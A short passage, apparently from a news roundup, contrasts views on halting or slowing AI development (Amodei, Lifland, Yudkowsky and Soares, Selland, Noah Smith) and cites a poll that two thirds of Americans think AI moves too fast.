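Amodei considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", but Lifland would start with one. Yudkowsky and Soares want a much longer halt than the waiting periods Lifland models would allow. The business lecturer Chris Selland tells PYMNTS that much of the concern about recursive self-improvement is exaggerated, and he expects companies to slow down on their own to match what the market can absorb. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith doubts that people are having the right debate.

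According to Rodriguez, two thirds of Americans across the political spectrum think AI is moving too fast. That figure suggests politicians would find support for a slowdown, but it doesn't show which rules people want or how long they would wait for better medicines.
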